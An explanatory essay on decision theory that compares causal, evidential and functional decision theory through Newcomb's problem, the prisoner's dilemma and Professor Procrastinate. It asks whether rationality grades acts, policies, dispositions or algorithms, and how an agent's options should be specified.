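# What a decision theory evaluates: acts, policies, dispositions or algorithms

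## What can a decision theory grade?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and what she wants. It takes her goals as given, whether she wants money, a quiet life or the welfare of strangers. Philosophers call a choice instrumentally rational if it best serves her goals, given her beliefs. The standard view is that she should maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The two best-known versions of this view, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), differ over which probabilities to use.

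Philosophers also disagree about what the word "rational" should describe. It usually describes a single act. But a person also has habits of choice, may follow rules, and reasons by a procedure that someone else could copy or simulate. All of these have good or bad results, so a theory could grade any of them. Ethicists call the kind of thing a theory grades its "evaluative focal point"; a plainer name is "object of evaluation".

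### Expected utility, reckoned two ways

A decision problem consists of options, states and outcomes. The agent chooses among the options. The states are the ways the world might be that affect how each option turns out, and an option and a state together determine an outcome.

Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Her utilities are 5 for going out and passing, 1 for studying and passing, −2 for going out and failing, and −8 for studying and failing. Going out is better whether she passes or fails, so she decides to go out. But she forgets that studying changes how likely she is to pass. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and going out has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2)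 = −0.6, so she should study.

So the probability of a state has to vary with the option, and the two theories part ways over what kind of variation counts. For EDT it is a matter of evidence. Write A for an option, S₁, S₂ and so on for the states, P for the agent's probabilities and U for her utilities. Then:

EU(A) = P(S₁ | A) × U(A & S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × U(A & S₂) + …

P(S₁ | A) is the conditional probability of S₁ given A, or roughly how confident she would be of S₁ if she learned that she does A.

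Evidence and influence can come apart, though. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some reason to expect heads on the next toss, but the earlier toss does nothing to the later one. The example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, and it motivates CDT's alternative, which counts only what the option would bring about:

EU(A) = P(A > S₁) × U(A & S₁) + P(A > S₂) × U(A & S₂) + …

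Here "A > S₁" abbreviates "if she were to do A, S₁ would obtain". Robert Stalnaker proposed this formula in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in a 1978 paper. Lewis preferred a version without the conditionals, which can lack a clear truth value, as in "if she were to toss the coin, it would land heads". He replaced the states with complete hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does now, and weighted each hypothesis by its unconditional probability. The two versions agree in the cases that matter here.

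For the student, CDT and EDT agree too, since her studying is evidence of a pass precisely because it helps to cause one.

### Newcomb's problem, opaque and transparent

The physicist William Newcomb invented the case that separates the two theories, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives this version. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is clear and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor whose forecasts of such choices have been right 99% of the time has already made his forecast and left. He put the million in B if he forecast that she would one-box, and left B empty if he forecast that she would two-box. She knows all of this.

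| | Box B is full (he forecast one-boxing) | Box B is empty (he forecast two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of EDT asks how likely the million is given each choice. If a dollar counts as one unit of utility, the expected value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the expected value of two-boxing is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So she one-boxes, and at these stakes she would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

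A follower of CDT reasons that nothing she does now can change the forecast. Let p be her probability that B is full, which is the same whichever option she considers. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more at every value of p, so she doesn't need to know p to decide. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes a retelling of the problem by James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, in which a psychologist stops you on Monday and holds out a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he had already paid a million dollars into your account if he thought you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he thought you would accept it.

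In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. The predictor fills B if he predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If she does see both full, taking both yields $1,001,000 and taking B alone yields $1,000,000, and CDT and EDT agree that she should take both. EDT no longer recommends one-boxing because, once she can see the million, her choice is not evidence about whether it is there. But a competent predictor foresees this, so followers of either theory will nearly always find B empty. Greene points out that in a world with such problems, both sorts of agent tend to end up poor.

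The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, with a second chooser in place of the predictor. Two people in separate rooms, who will have no later dealings with each other, each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These payoffs match the table above, with the other person's cooperation corresponding to a full box. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other person does. But if the two are psychological twins who reason alike, they will both cooperate or both defect, and twins who cooperate each get a thousand times as much as twins who defect.

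EDT and CDT can disagree even when the two prisoners aren't certain to choose alike. In Schwarz's example, each prisoner serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight years. Suppose a prisoner is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. Using conditional probabilities, as EDT requires, she expects to serve 2.4 years if she stays silent and 4 if she confesses, so EDT favours silence. CDT still favours confessing.

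### Act, policy, disposition, algorithm

Suppose Nora takes only box B in the opaque version. A theory could grade at least four things about her.

Her *act* is what she did in one situation at one time. She may have done it on a whim or on the toss of a coin, so knowing that she one-boxed today doesn't settle what she would do tomorrow.

A *policy* is a complete rule that assigns an act to every piece of information she might receive. Nora may have settled on the rule "always one-box" long before she saw any boxes. In the opaque version she has the same information whether B is full or empty, so there are just two policies and they match the two acts. The transparent version has four, because she might see B full or see it empty, and she has two options either way. With a 99% reliable predictor they have these average values, reckoned before she has seen anything:

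| If she sees B full | If she sees B empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take B alone | Take B alone | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take B alone | $10,010 |

How much money an agent gets depends almost entirely on the left-hand column, that is, on what she would do if she saw a full box. This is true even if she never sees one. Someone whose policy is to take both boxes will usually find B empty because of what she would do if it were full.

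A *disposition* is a standing tendency to choose in a certain way. It is a fact about Nora's psychology, like being punctual, and she could be disposed to one-box without having put any rule into words. Other people can detect a disposition, and a predictor who studied her last night may well have detected hers. If he did, her disposition helped cause both his forecast and her act this morning, while the act had no effect on the forecast.

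An *algorithm* is the mathematical function from information to choice that Nora computes when she deliberates. Unlike a disposition, it need not be hers alone. Two calculators will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's answer; they agree because they compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares, who give this example, think an accurate predictor's model of Nora likewise reaches the same answer as her deliberation because both compute the same function. Their functional decision theory (FDT) therefore has the agent ask which output of that function would have the best results. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) contrasts this with the more familiar question of which physical action would have the best results.

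These four things usually match, so we rarely need to separate them in everyday talk, but they can differ. A woman with a settled disposition to one-box might, just once, take both boxes. If the predictor had based its prediction on her disposition, she would get $1,001,000, the largest sum in the problem, by an act that went against her policy and disposition.

### Why the choice of object matters

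Suppose a thousand committed one-boxers and a thousand committed two-boxers each face the opaque version once, and the predictor is right 99% of the time about both groups. Of the one-boxers, 990 get $1,000,000 and ten get nothing, an average of $990,000. Of the two-boxers, ten get $1,001,000 and 990 get $1,000, an average of $11,000. Anyone who grades types of agent will rate the one-boxers far higher.

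Since the contents of the boxes are already fixed when she chooses, each one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind, whether she is one of the 990 who got rich or the ten who found nothing. Anyone who judges acts by what they cause will therefore rate her act $1,000 worse than taking both boxes, and will say that a two-boxer who got only $1,000 did the best she could with the boxes in front of her.

Both descriptions are correct, and nobody in the debate disputes the arithmetic. EDT grades acts rather than types, although the figures it gives for the two acts happen to equal the averages for the two types. The transparent version shows this. Agents disposed to take only B when they see it is full still do far better on average, but a follower of EDT who sees the million takes both boxes, because she grades the act given everything she now knows.

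### Direct and indirect evaluation

A theory that grades dispositions or policies can still grade acts, by a further step. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) describes this step with a distinction from moral philosophy. A theory evaluates something *directly* when it grades the thing by the thing's own expected results, and *indirectly* when it grades the thing by its fit with something else that the theory evaluates directly.

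Ord (2008), in *How To Be a Consequentialist About Everything*, defines the ethical models. Under act-consequentialism, an act is right if and only if it would lead to a better outcome than any available alternative act. Under rule-consequentialism, the best set of rules is the one whose widespread adoption would lead to a better outcome than that of any available alternative set, and an act is right if and only if it complies with that set. A right act under rule-consequentialism can therefore have worse consequences than another available act. A theory may also grade only what it evaluates directly. For example, one form of motive-consequentialism that Ord describes grades a person's motives by their results and does not grade her acts.

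A theory may also grade several kinds of things directly, without deriving one grade from another. In *Is Global Consequentialism More Expressive Than Act Consequentialism?*, Thornley says that for a global consequentialist, an act is right when it has at least as much expected value as any other act, and a set of motives is right for a person to have when having it has at least as much expected value as having any other set.

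The same patterns can arise in Newcomb's problem. Suppose Nora could acquire a disposition before the predictor examines her, and everyone evaluates results causally, as CDT does. A one-boxing disposition would cause the predictor to fill box B, so it is the better disposition to have by CDT's formula.

| What the theory grades directly | The disposition to one-box | The act of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
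| Acts only | No grade | Irrational |
| Dispositions, with acts graded by their fit | Rational | Rational |
| Dispositions and acts, each by its own results | Rational | Irrational |

The bottom row is a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says causal decision theorists could take. On this view, a rational person would prepare for the problem by developing a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing would still be irrational.

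FDT is harder to classify. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares leave it unclear whether they mean to assess acts, agents, decision procedures or their outputs. He reads their main argument as a search for the best procedure to run, with acts graded only indirectly. On that reading, he concludes, FDT is not a rival to CDT and EDT, which grade acts directly. Abram Demski, who defends similar theories, replied with a sharper criterion that grades whole policies by their expected utility, calculated from the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent learns her own position in it.

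The dispute is about which of these things "rational" applies to first, and whether the others are graded by their relation to it or independently. It would be easy to settle if everyone accepted that an act can be irrational even though the algorithm that produces it is the one to have. In a 2026 exchange, a reader proposed a similar split to Schmied, who writes online about decision theory, and compared it to the one between act and rule utilitarianism. Schmied answered that defenders of FDT and its relatives make a stranger claim, that the correct act is the one that looks irrational locally. A commenter on *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, was also reluctant to call such acts irrational. The post suggested that people would accept the theory's advice more readily if it were presented as advice about commitments, but the commenter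 would not yet concede that "we should force our future selves to be irrational".

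## What does an agent choose among?

A decision theory needs a list of an agent's options before it can rank them. Expected utility can't supply the list, because every proposition has an expected utility. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, points out that the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago has a very high expected utility, yet there is no sense in which anyone ought to bring it about today. The rules of roulette fix a player's options, but elsewhere a theorist has to specify them, and that specification can change what the agent should do.

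In Hedden's test case, a hiker named Jane comes to a raging creek. She can ford it, walk upstream to look for an easier crossing, or turn back. She is in fact strong enough to get across, but the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she has serious doubts. Suppose she values crossing here at 10, the detour upstream at 6, turning back at 0 and a fall into the rapids at −40. She thinks she has a 60% chance of getting across if she wades in.

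### Functions and propositions

For Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book is a founding text of modern decision theory, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state of the world. The states lie outside the agent's control and are what she is uncertain about, as Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains. Jane's acts then look like this:

| | She is strong enough (60%) | She is too weak (40%) | Expected utility |
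|---|---|---|---|
| Wade in | Gets across: 10 | Falls into the rapids: −40 | −10 |
| Go upstream | Detour: 6 | Detour: 6 | 6 |
| Turn back | Home early: 0 | Home early: 0 | 0 |

Jane should go upstream. The risk of failure needs no special treatment, since it has its own column. But another function, with "gets across" in both columns, would be worth 10, and nothing in the idea of a function shows that Jane can't choose it. We still have to specify which functions correspond to things she can do, and Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, thinks that converting concrete acts into Savage's functions is far from trivial.

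Richard Jeffrey, whose work is the classic source for EDT, treated acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. This lets an agent assign probabilities to states given her acts, which EDT requires. Hedden quotes Jeffrey's 1965 definition of an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". This definition seems to make "Jane fords the creek" one of Jane's options, since she does have the power to ford it. Fording a creek means getting across, so the probability that she falls into the rapids given that she fords it is zero. The expected utility of fording is therefore 10, and according to EDT she should ford. Hedden thinks this is clearly the wrong advice. Jane isn't in a position to know that she can get across, and it would be bizarre to call her irrational for walking upstream.

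Schwarz finds the same fault in a case where you come across a shrub whose berries may be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. They are in fact blueberries, so you can eat a blueberry. But if "you eat a blueberry" counts as an option, the calculation leaves out the risk of poison.

A description can also be too vague. Suppose you will be rewarded for closing your eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them on purpose. You can't make yourself close them unintentionally, so you keep them open. If you did close them, it would most likely be by accident, so "you close your eyes" has a high expected utility even though no choice of yours would earn the reward.

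David Lewis's definition (1981) excludes such vague descriptions. For him, an agent's options are the most specific propositions about his present action that he can make true at will. Jane's options therefore depend on what "at will" means, which Lewis didn't explain. If being able to ford is enough, fording is an option and she should ford. If her will has to be enough whatever her strength turns out to be, she can choose to wade in but not to ford, and she should go upstream.

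Hedden takes Jeffrey and Lewis to count whatever an agent is able to do as an option. Schwarz objected in a 2017 blog post that neither held that view. A later remark of Jeffrey's, which Hedden quotes, supports Schwarz: an option is roughly a sentence that the agent "can be sure is true, if he wishes it to be true". Jane can't be sure of getting across, however much she wishes it, so by this standard getting across isn't one of her options.

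### Acts that can fail

Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, blames this kind of mistake on an assumption that agents always succeed in performing the acts they choose. He imagines choosing between a film and an evening with a book when there is a 50% chance of a bus strike that would keep him from the cinema. The chance of a strike matters to his choice, but the expected utility of going to the film averages only over outcomes in which he goes, so the calculation leaves it out.

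The same problem arises for simpler acts. Suppose someone offers you $10 to wiggle your left index finger ten minutes from now, or $100 to wiggle your right one, which is paralysed and may not recover by then. If wiggling a finger counts as an option, you should choose the right finger, however unlikely it is to recover.

The natural repair is to include tryings among the options. If the chance that the right finger will move is p, trying to move it is worth $100 × p, so you should choose it only if p is above 10%. For Jane, trying to ford is worth −10, so she should go upstream. Pollock once accepted this view but gave it up because people can't always try. If you have watched a wooden block burn to ash, nothing you do would count as trying to paint it red. And since some time always passes between a decision and the act, you can never be certain that you will still be able to try.

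So the chance of being able to try has to enter the calculation as well. Multiplying the value of trying by that chance gives the wrong answer, as Pollock shows with a small example. You get $10 whatever you do. A would bring you another $10, but there is only a 50% chance that you'll be able to try it. B would certainly bring you another $1. A is the better choice, yet 0.5 × $20 = $10, which is less than B's $11. The multiplication has wrongly discounted the $10 you were going to get anyway. Pollock therefore counts only what trying would add:

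expected utility of A = P(can try A) × [value of trying A − value of doing nothing, given that you can try A]

"Doing nothing" here means doing none of the alternatives. A now scores 0.5 × ($20 − $10) = $5 and B scores $1. For Jane, suppose staying on the bank is worth 0 and there is a 50% chance that a landslide has closed the upstream path at its start. Going upstream then scores 0.5 × 6 = 3, which is still higher than 0 for turning back and −10 for fording.

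Pollock then shows that this formula puts acts in the same order as the ordinary expected value of what he calls conditional policies. The policy for A is to attempt A if one is able to, and otherwise to do none of the alternatives. In the money example, the policy for A is worth 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $10 = $15 and the policy for B is worth $11, which exceed the guaranteed $10 by the same $5 and $1. So one can keep the ordinary formula by applying it to conditional policies instead of acts. These policies are much smaller than the policies in Newcomb's problem, which cover every piece of information the agent might receive. Pollock notes, though, that one could extend them to policies such as "do A if P, and B if not".

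### Decisions

Hedden argues that an agent's options at a given moment are all and only the decisions she can make at that moment. In his view, an "ought" that takes account of her uncertainty should guide her, give others a fair basis for criticising her, and let them predict what she will do if she is rational. He thinks it can do this only if she is able to take each of her options, believes that she can, and has the same options as anyone with the same beliefs and desires.

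The last constraint is that agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. Suppose a second hiker, Twin Jane, has exactly Jane's beliefs and desires and stands at a creek of her own, but is too weak to ford it. If the two have different options, they ought to do different things, though neither can tell which of them she is. Limiting options to what an agent *knows* she can do doesn't solve this. If both women were confident of getting across, Jane would know that she could ford the creek and Twin Jane would merely believe it, so their options would still differ.

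Treating decisions as an agent's options looks safer. Hedden adopts the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that a person can make any decision she doesn't believe would be ineffective. Jane has doubts about fording but doesn't believe she would fail, so she can decide to ford, go upstream or turn back, and so can her twin. If deciding to ford would lead her to wade in, that decision is worth −10, and both women should decide to go upstream.

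Pollock had already considered this idea and rejected it. His wife might be angry if he decided to run for Congress but excited if he ran, and he thought her reaction to the decision shouldn't count for or against running. Hedden counts such effects on purpose. Suppose you believe that God punishes people who decide to skip church but forgives those who sleep through the alarm. If you are likely enough to oversleep, staying at home may have the highest expected utility, even though deciding to stay at home would be disastrous. Hedden seems right, because if Pollock can run only by deciding to, his wife's anger at the decision should count against running.

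Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that Hedden's constraints can't all be true. Any person at any moment could have a duplicate, in exactly the same mental state, who is killed an instant later by a bus she never saw. The duplicate has no time to do anything, even finish making a decision, so by the ability constraint she has no options. But if options depend only on mental states, the original has none either. The same argument applies to everyone at every moment, so nobody would ever have any options.

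Koon gives up the idea that options depend only on the mind. He keeps the ability constraint, since without it people could be at fault for failing to cure cancer last Tuesday. Hedden has conceded in other work that people need time to decide, and called this a way they fall short of ideal rationality. Koon replies that his argument leaves people with no options at all, which is worse than being imperfectly rational because there would be nothing for "ought" to guide.

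Koon also gives a less exotic case. A man can invest his savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. He doesn't know that a guardian angel would block a decision to jump but would not otherwise interfere. He buys the tickets. Hedden's 2012 view was that rational requirements don't apply to someone watched in this way. Koon thinks the man is plainly open to criticism for not investing, and that the angel has removed only one of his three options. Koon admits that this has an awkward result. If the angel had secretly blocked investing instead, buying the tickets would have been the best option the man really had, even though he believed he was passing up a better one.

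On Koon's own account, an option is a complete setting, over a short interval, of every muscle and mental faculty under the agent's conscious control. Jane has an enormous number of options, including many slightly different ways of stepping into the water or turning upstream. Fording the creek isn't one of them, because whether she gets across depends on what the water does next. Her best option is presumably one that starts her along the upstream path. Koon would let an option extend much further into the future when the agent is resolute and her surroundings are stable.

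Schwarz thinks that treating an agent's options as decisions is nearly right, but that ordinary descriptions of decisions fail for the same reasons as ordinary descriptions of acts. His main example, taken from Jeffrey, is a marksman who adjusts his aim as the wind changes and can hold the rifle in thousands of slightly different ways. "He decides to shoot at the target" fits all of them, and although "he decides to set his joints at these exact angles" picks out one, he doesn't know the angles. Jeffrey's solution was to represent a choice as a gamble, which for Jane would be a 60% chance of getting across and a 40% chance of the rapids. Schwarz likes this but asks where the probabilities come from, since they have to change when she learns something new about the creek or her legs.

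Schwarz suggests adding a set of bare labels to the model, one for each internal state that can control what the agent does. Call Jane's label for wading in X. X doesn't describe anything, but she has a probability of 60% for getting across given X, which she can revise after wading a few more creeks. X is then worth −10, and she should choose the label that usually takes her upstream. He says a description like "wade in" works just as well for everyday purposes. He sets aside cases in which something could stop the agent from making a decision, because he thinks decision theory applies only where the agent has full control over her decisions. This restriction excludes Koon's man with the guardian angel, so Schwarz doesn't answer that objection.

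### Professor Procrastinate

Unlike Jane, who doubts her strength, someone may be sure that he could do a thing and equally sure that he won't. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the best-known example in 1986, and Chung's *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (2019) retells it. A professor is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off, and nobody would review the book. Let accepting and writing be worth 10, declining 5, and accepting without writing 0.

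The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original case to Holly Goldman (1978) and sets out the two standard answers. According to possibilism, an agent ought to perform an act if it belongs to the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life. Procrastinate can accept and then write, so he ought to accept. According to actualism, an agent ought to perform an act if doing so would lead to a better outcome than doing anything else would. Procrastinate would end up with 0 if he accepted and 5 if he declined, so he ought to decline.

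Both sides can agree about what Procrastinate is able to do. Goldman distinguished two senses of ability. In the first, a person can carry out a course of action if she can take the first step, would then be able to take the second, and so on to the end. In the second, she can do it only if wanting now to do it would result in her doing it. Procrastinate can accept and write in the first sense but not in the second. The two sides disagree about which sense determines the options that matter. Goldman started with the first sense but dropped it, because people can't use advice to follow a course of action that they wouldn't complete no matter what they now intended.

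The usual objection to possibilism is that acting on it may bring about the worst result. If Procrastinate accepts, as possibilism requires, the review never gets written, and the example can be changed to make the stakes as high as one likes. Possibilists answer that his duty to accept is unconditional and that he also has a conditional duty to decline, given that he won't write. Christopher Woodard moved the case from morality to self-interest, which is closer to decision theory. In his version, it would be best for Smith to buy a plane ticket and board, but she is afraid of flying and would not board if she bought one. It is hard to believe that she should buy the ticket anyway. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, replies that boarding is still under her control, and that this is what matters.

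Actualism has the opposite weakness, since it seems to excuse people from obligations because of their own failings. Jackson and Pargetter's version also implies that Procrastinate ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and write, because accepting and writing is better than what would happen if he declined. He can't do both. In a passage that the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they answer that he can do everything he ought. If he did accept and write, it would be false that he wouldn't write, so he would never have been obliged to decline. Hedden replies that this works only for an "ought" that depends on the facts. If the "ought" depends on Procrastinate's beliefs, writing the review later can't change what he believes now.

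Hedden traces the contradiction to the use of two lists of options. If the options are accepting and declining, declining is better. If accepting is split into accepting-and-writing and accepting-without-writing, accepting-and-writing is best. Jackson and Pargetter were content with more than one list. They wrote that choosing the right set of options "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to", in a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009).

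On Hedden's view, Procrastinate's only options are the decisions he can make now. Since he believes he wouldn't carry out a decision to accept and write, Bratman's view implies that he can't make that decision. Even if he could, it would have a low expected utility. So he should decide to decline. He may still deserve criticism for being weak-willed, or for believing without good evidence that he is, but his decision is rational.

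### Policies and dispositions as options

The same difficulty can arise in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose that on the evening before the predictor examines her, Nora considers the policy of taking only B if she sees that it is full. Its average winnings are far higher than those from taking both. But she expects that once she sees the million, she will take the extra thousand too. In Goldman's first sense of ability, she can follow the policy, since she could decide on it tonight and leave the thousand behind tomorrow. In the second sense she can't, unless wanting tonight to follow it would be enough to make her do so.

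Savage's and Jeffrey's frameworks can both include policies. For Savage, a policy assigns a result to each state, just as an act does. The proposition "Nora follows this policy" is an option on Jeffrey's definition if it is in her power to make it true. Pollock evaluates a simple kind of policy. Lewis is stricter, because his options describe only the agent's *present* action, so they cover what Nora does tomorrow only if something she does tonight settles it.

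Hedden holds that rationality makes demands only on a person at a moment, so he excludes policies and all other sequences of acts. Nora's *decision* to follow the policy can be an option, but Bratman's view excludes even that if she is convinced that she wouldn't carry it out. Schwarz's labels can stand for making a commitment, and whether she keeps it is only something she thinks more or less likely, like Jane's getting across. On Koon's account, a policy could be an option only if Nora were resolute enough, and her circumstances stable enough, for an option to extend that far ahead.

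Dispositions fit all these accounts less well. "Nora is disposed to one-box" is a proposition like any other, but few people can make such a proposition true just by choosing to. Schwarz similarly points out that you can't make yourself believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia by an act of will. Nora could perhaps acquire the disposition in time by practising, or by making a promise to someone she would hate to disappoint. Practising and promising are then her options, and the disposition is one of their effects.

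A theory could still grade policies or dispositions even if agents can't choose them. People grade many things that nobody chooses, such as a person's eyesight or memory. To get from "Nora can't choose her disposition" to "her disposition is neither rational nor irrational", one needs the further premise that rationality applies only to what the agent controls.

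## Why do most decision theorists grade acts?

The usual case for grading acts relies on that further premise. To call a choice irrational is to criticise the person who made it, and criticism seems fair only if it concerns something that was up to her. When Nora stands before the boxes, it is up to her whether to take one or two, but not what sort of person she was last night, when the predictor examined her, or what he did as a result. So to judge how well she chooses now, we should judge her act and treat her past character as part of her situation.

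In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells uses an agent's "circumstance" to mean whichever of Lewis's causal hypotheses is true of her. He thinks her circumstance should play no part in judging her decision, because nothing she does now affects which hypothesis is true. He compares this to card games, where we don't blame people for a bad hand or praise them for a good one.

An act-grader can still advise Nora to develop a one-boxing disposition beforehand, but would deny that the merit of developing it makes leaving $1,000 behind rational. David Gauthier and other defenders of dispositions believe that it does.

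### Rachel and Irene

Joyce gives the best-known defence of this position in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), using the story of the psychologist and the thousand-dollar bill. Greene notes that Joyce adapted it from Jordan Howard Sobel, who thought that the story about boxes could confuse people and make one-boxing look better than it is. The bill story makes it clearer that refusing the money on Monday can't affect what was deposited the previous Friday.

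Irene refuses the bill and is rich, while Rachel takes it and has $1,000. Yudkowsky quotes their conversation in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel answers that she isn't the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse. She knew this, and knew that he did too, so she had good reason to think the million wasn't in her account. She took the $1,000 because it was the most she could get.

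Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce thinks Rachel should say yes, because being that type would have made her rich. Irene takes this as an admission that taking the bill wasn't smart. But according to Joyce, Rachel can wish she were a refuser and still think that people of either type should take the bill. She is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

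On Monday, Irene could get $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 and chose the smaller sum, while Rachel could get nothing or $1,000 and chose the larger. Rachel would happily swap situations with Irene, but she would still take the extra $1,000.

Gibbard and Harper had already reached the same conclusion in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). They argued that if someone is very good at predicting what people will do, and richly rewards those he expects to be irrational, then irrational people will be rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), quotes them with approval but prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because the irrational act doesn't cause the reward. He writes that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million".

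### Two ways she might have been different

Rachel's defence depends on keeping two suppositions apart:

| Supposition | Friday's deposit | What Rachel ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| None: she is the taking type, and takes the bill | $0 | $1,000 |
| She had been the refusing type all along | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| She had refused on Monday, with Friday as it was | $0 | $0 |

In *Is there a cost to two-boxing in Newcomb cases?*, Pruss (2010) describes a two-boxer called Tamara. She would have got a lot more if she had been disposed to one-box, but a bit less if she had one-boxed. He concludes that whether she should have the disposition and whether she should one-box are separate questions.

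Only the bottom row matters to an act-grader. Gibbard and Harper start from the idea that someone making a decision asks, for each act she considers, what would happen if she performed it. On Monday, Rachel is considering whether to take a bill. She isn't considering which type of person to have been on Friday, and neither taking the bill nor refusing it would change her type.

But people don't always use "if" this way. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep, and who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. We would naturally say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. Philosophers call this a "backtracking" conditional, because we reason back from the supposed change to something earlier. Reasoning this way about Rachel, we would say that if she had refused the bill, she would have been the refusing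 type, and the million would have been in her account.

The same article allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that they don't mean backtracking conditionals, which Lewis also excludes. But stipulating what a conditional means doesn't show that we should base our choices on it, so act-graders still need the argument from control. The backtracking conditional is a poor guide for Rachel if nothing she can do on Monday would bring about the happy ending it describes.

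Pruss thinks the answer would change if the prediction might not have been made had Tamara chosen otherwise. He is optimistic that her choice would then help to explain the prediction, even though the prediction came first. He thinks a causal theorist should be willing to count explanation along with causation, and so should one-box. Defenders of two-boxing therefore need to claim both that the prediction came first and that it would have been the same whatever she chose.

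### Envying a choice

Yudkowsky thinks that Rachel's reply fails. It makes sense to envy someone's genes if a powerful being hands out money for genes, but the predictor rewards anyone he expects to take only box B, whatever their genes or reasoning. So Irene differs from Rachel only in her choice, and Rachel was free to make the same one. Yudkowsky's advice is "Just do the act you envy." He also imagines that your daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal, that box A contains a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and that box B may contain one with a 95% chance. If you would then wish with all your might that taking only B were the reasonable choice, he thinks you should change your idea of what is reasonable.

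Joyce's Rachel answers that she doesn't envy Irene's act, because the same act would have left Rachel with nothing. She envies the combination of refusing the bill and having a million in the bank. Yudkowsky could reply that if Rachel had been going to refuse, the million would have been there, but this is the backtracking conditional again. He also says that Rachel merely wishes she had a disposition to choose differently, but Joyce already allows her that wish. So the envy argument works only for someone who already accepts backtracking or grades something other than the act on Monday.

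However, it does bring out a real difference between Newcomb's problem and ordinary luck. Wells compares the problem to Bluecomb, in which box B holds the million if a reliable observer judged yesterday that you have blue eyes. A blue-eyed man who takes only B every month will grow far richer than a green-eyed man who takes both, but he throws away $1,000 a month. He is clearly rich because of his eyes. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on a brain scan and fills B if the scan shows a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. He thinks that one-boxers are rich because of this property, just as the blue-eyed man is rich because of his eyes. Schwarz similarly points out that people who fly first class are rich, but that this is no reason to buy a first-class ticket.

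The comparison isn't perfect. A blue-eyed man could start taking both boxes and make $1,001,000 nearly every month. Nobody could do that in Newcomb's problem, because someone who regularly took both boxes would be unlikely to have the neural property. So Yudkowsky is right that the reward follows the choice in a way that it doesn't follow eye colour. But an agent has or lacks the property before choosing, and one who lacks it can't get it by taking one box.

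### Is the act any more up to her than her character?

Act-graders can seem to separate acts from character too sharply. People have some control over their characters. Rachel could have spent years practising turning down money, just as an unpunctual person can learn to be on time. Her acts also depend on her character, since the psychologist can forecast what she'll do on Monday only because it results from what she was like on Friday. If her character on Friday wasn't up to her, it is hard to see why the act it produced should be.

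Act-graders can accept both points. They don't have to claim that an act has no causes. Refusing the bill is up to Rachel because she would refuse it if she decided to. Her character on Friday doesn't depend on Monday's decision in this way. If she had practised for years, each step would have been an act that act-graders could grade by what it was likely to achieve at the time.

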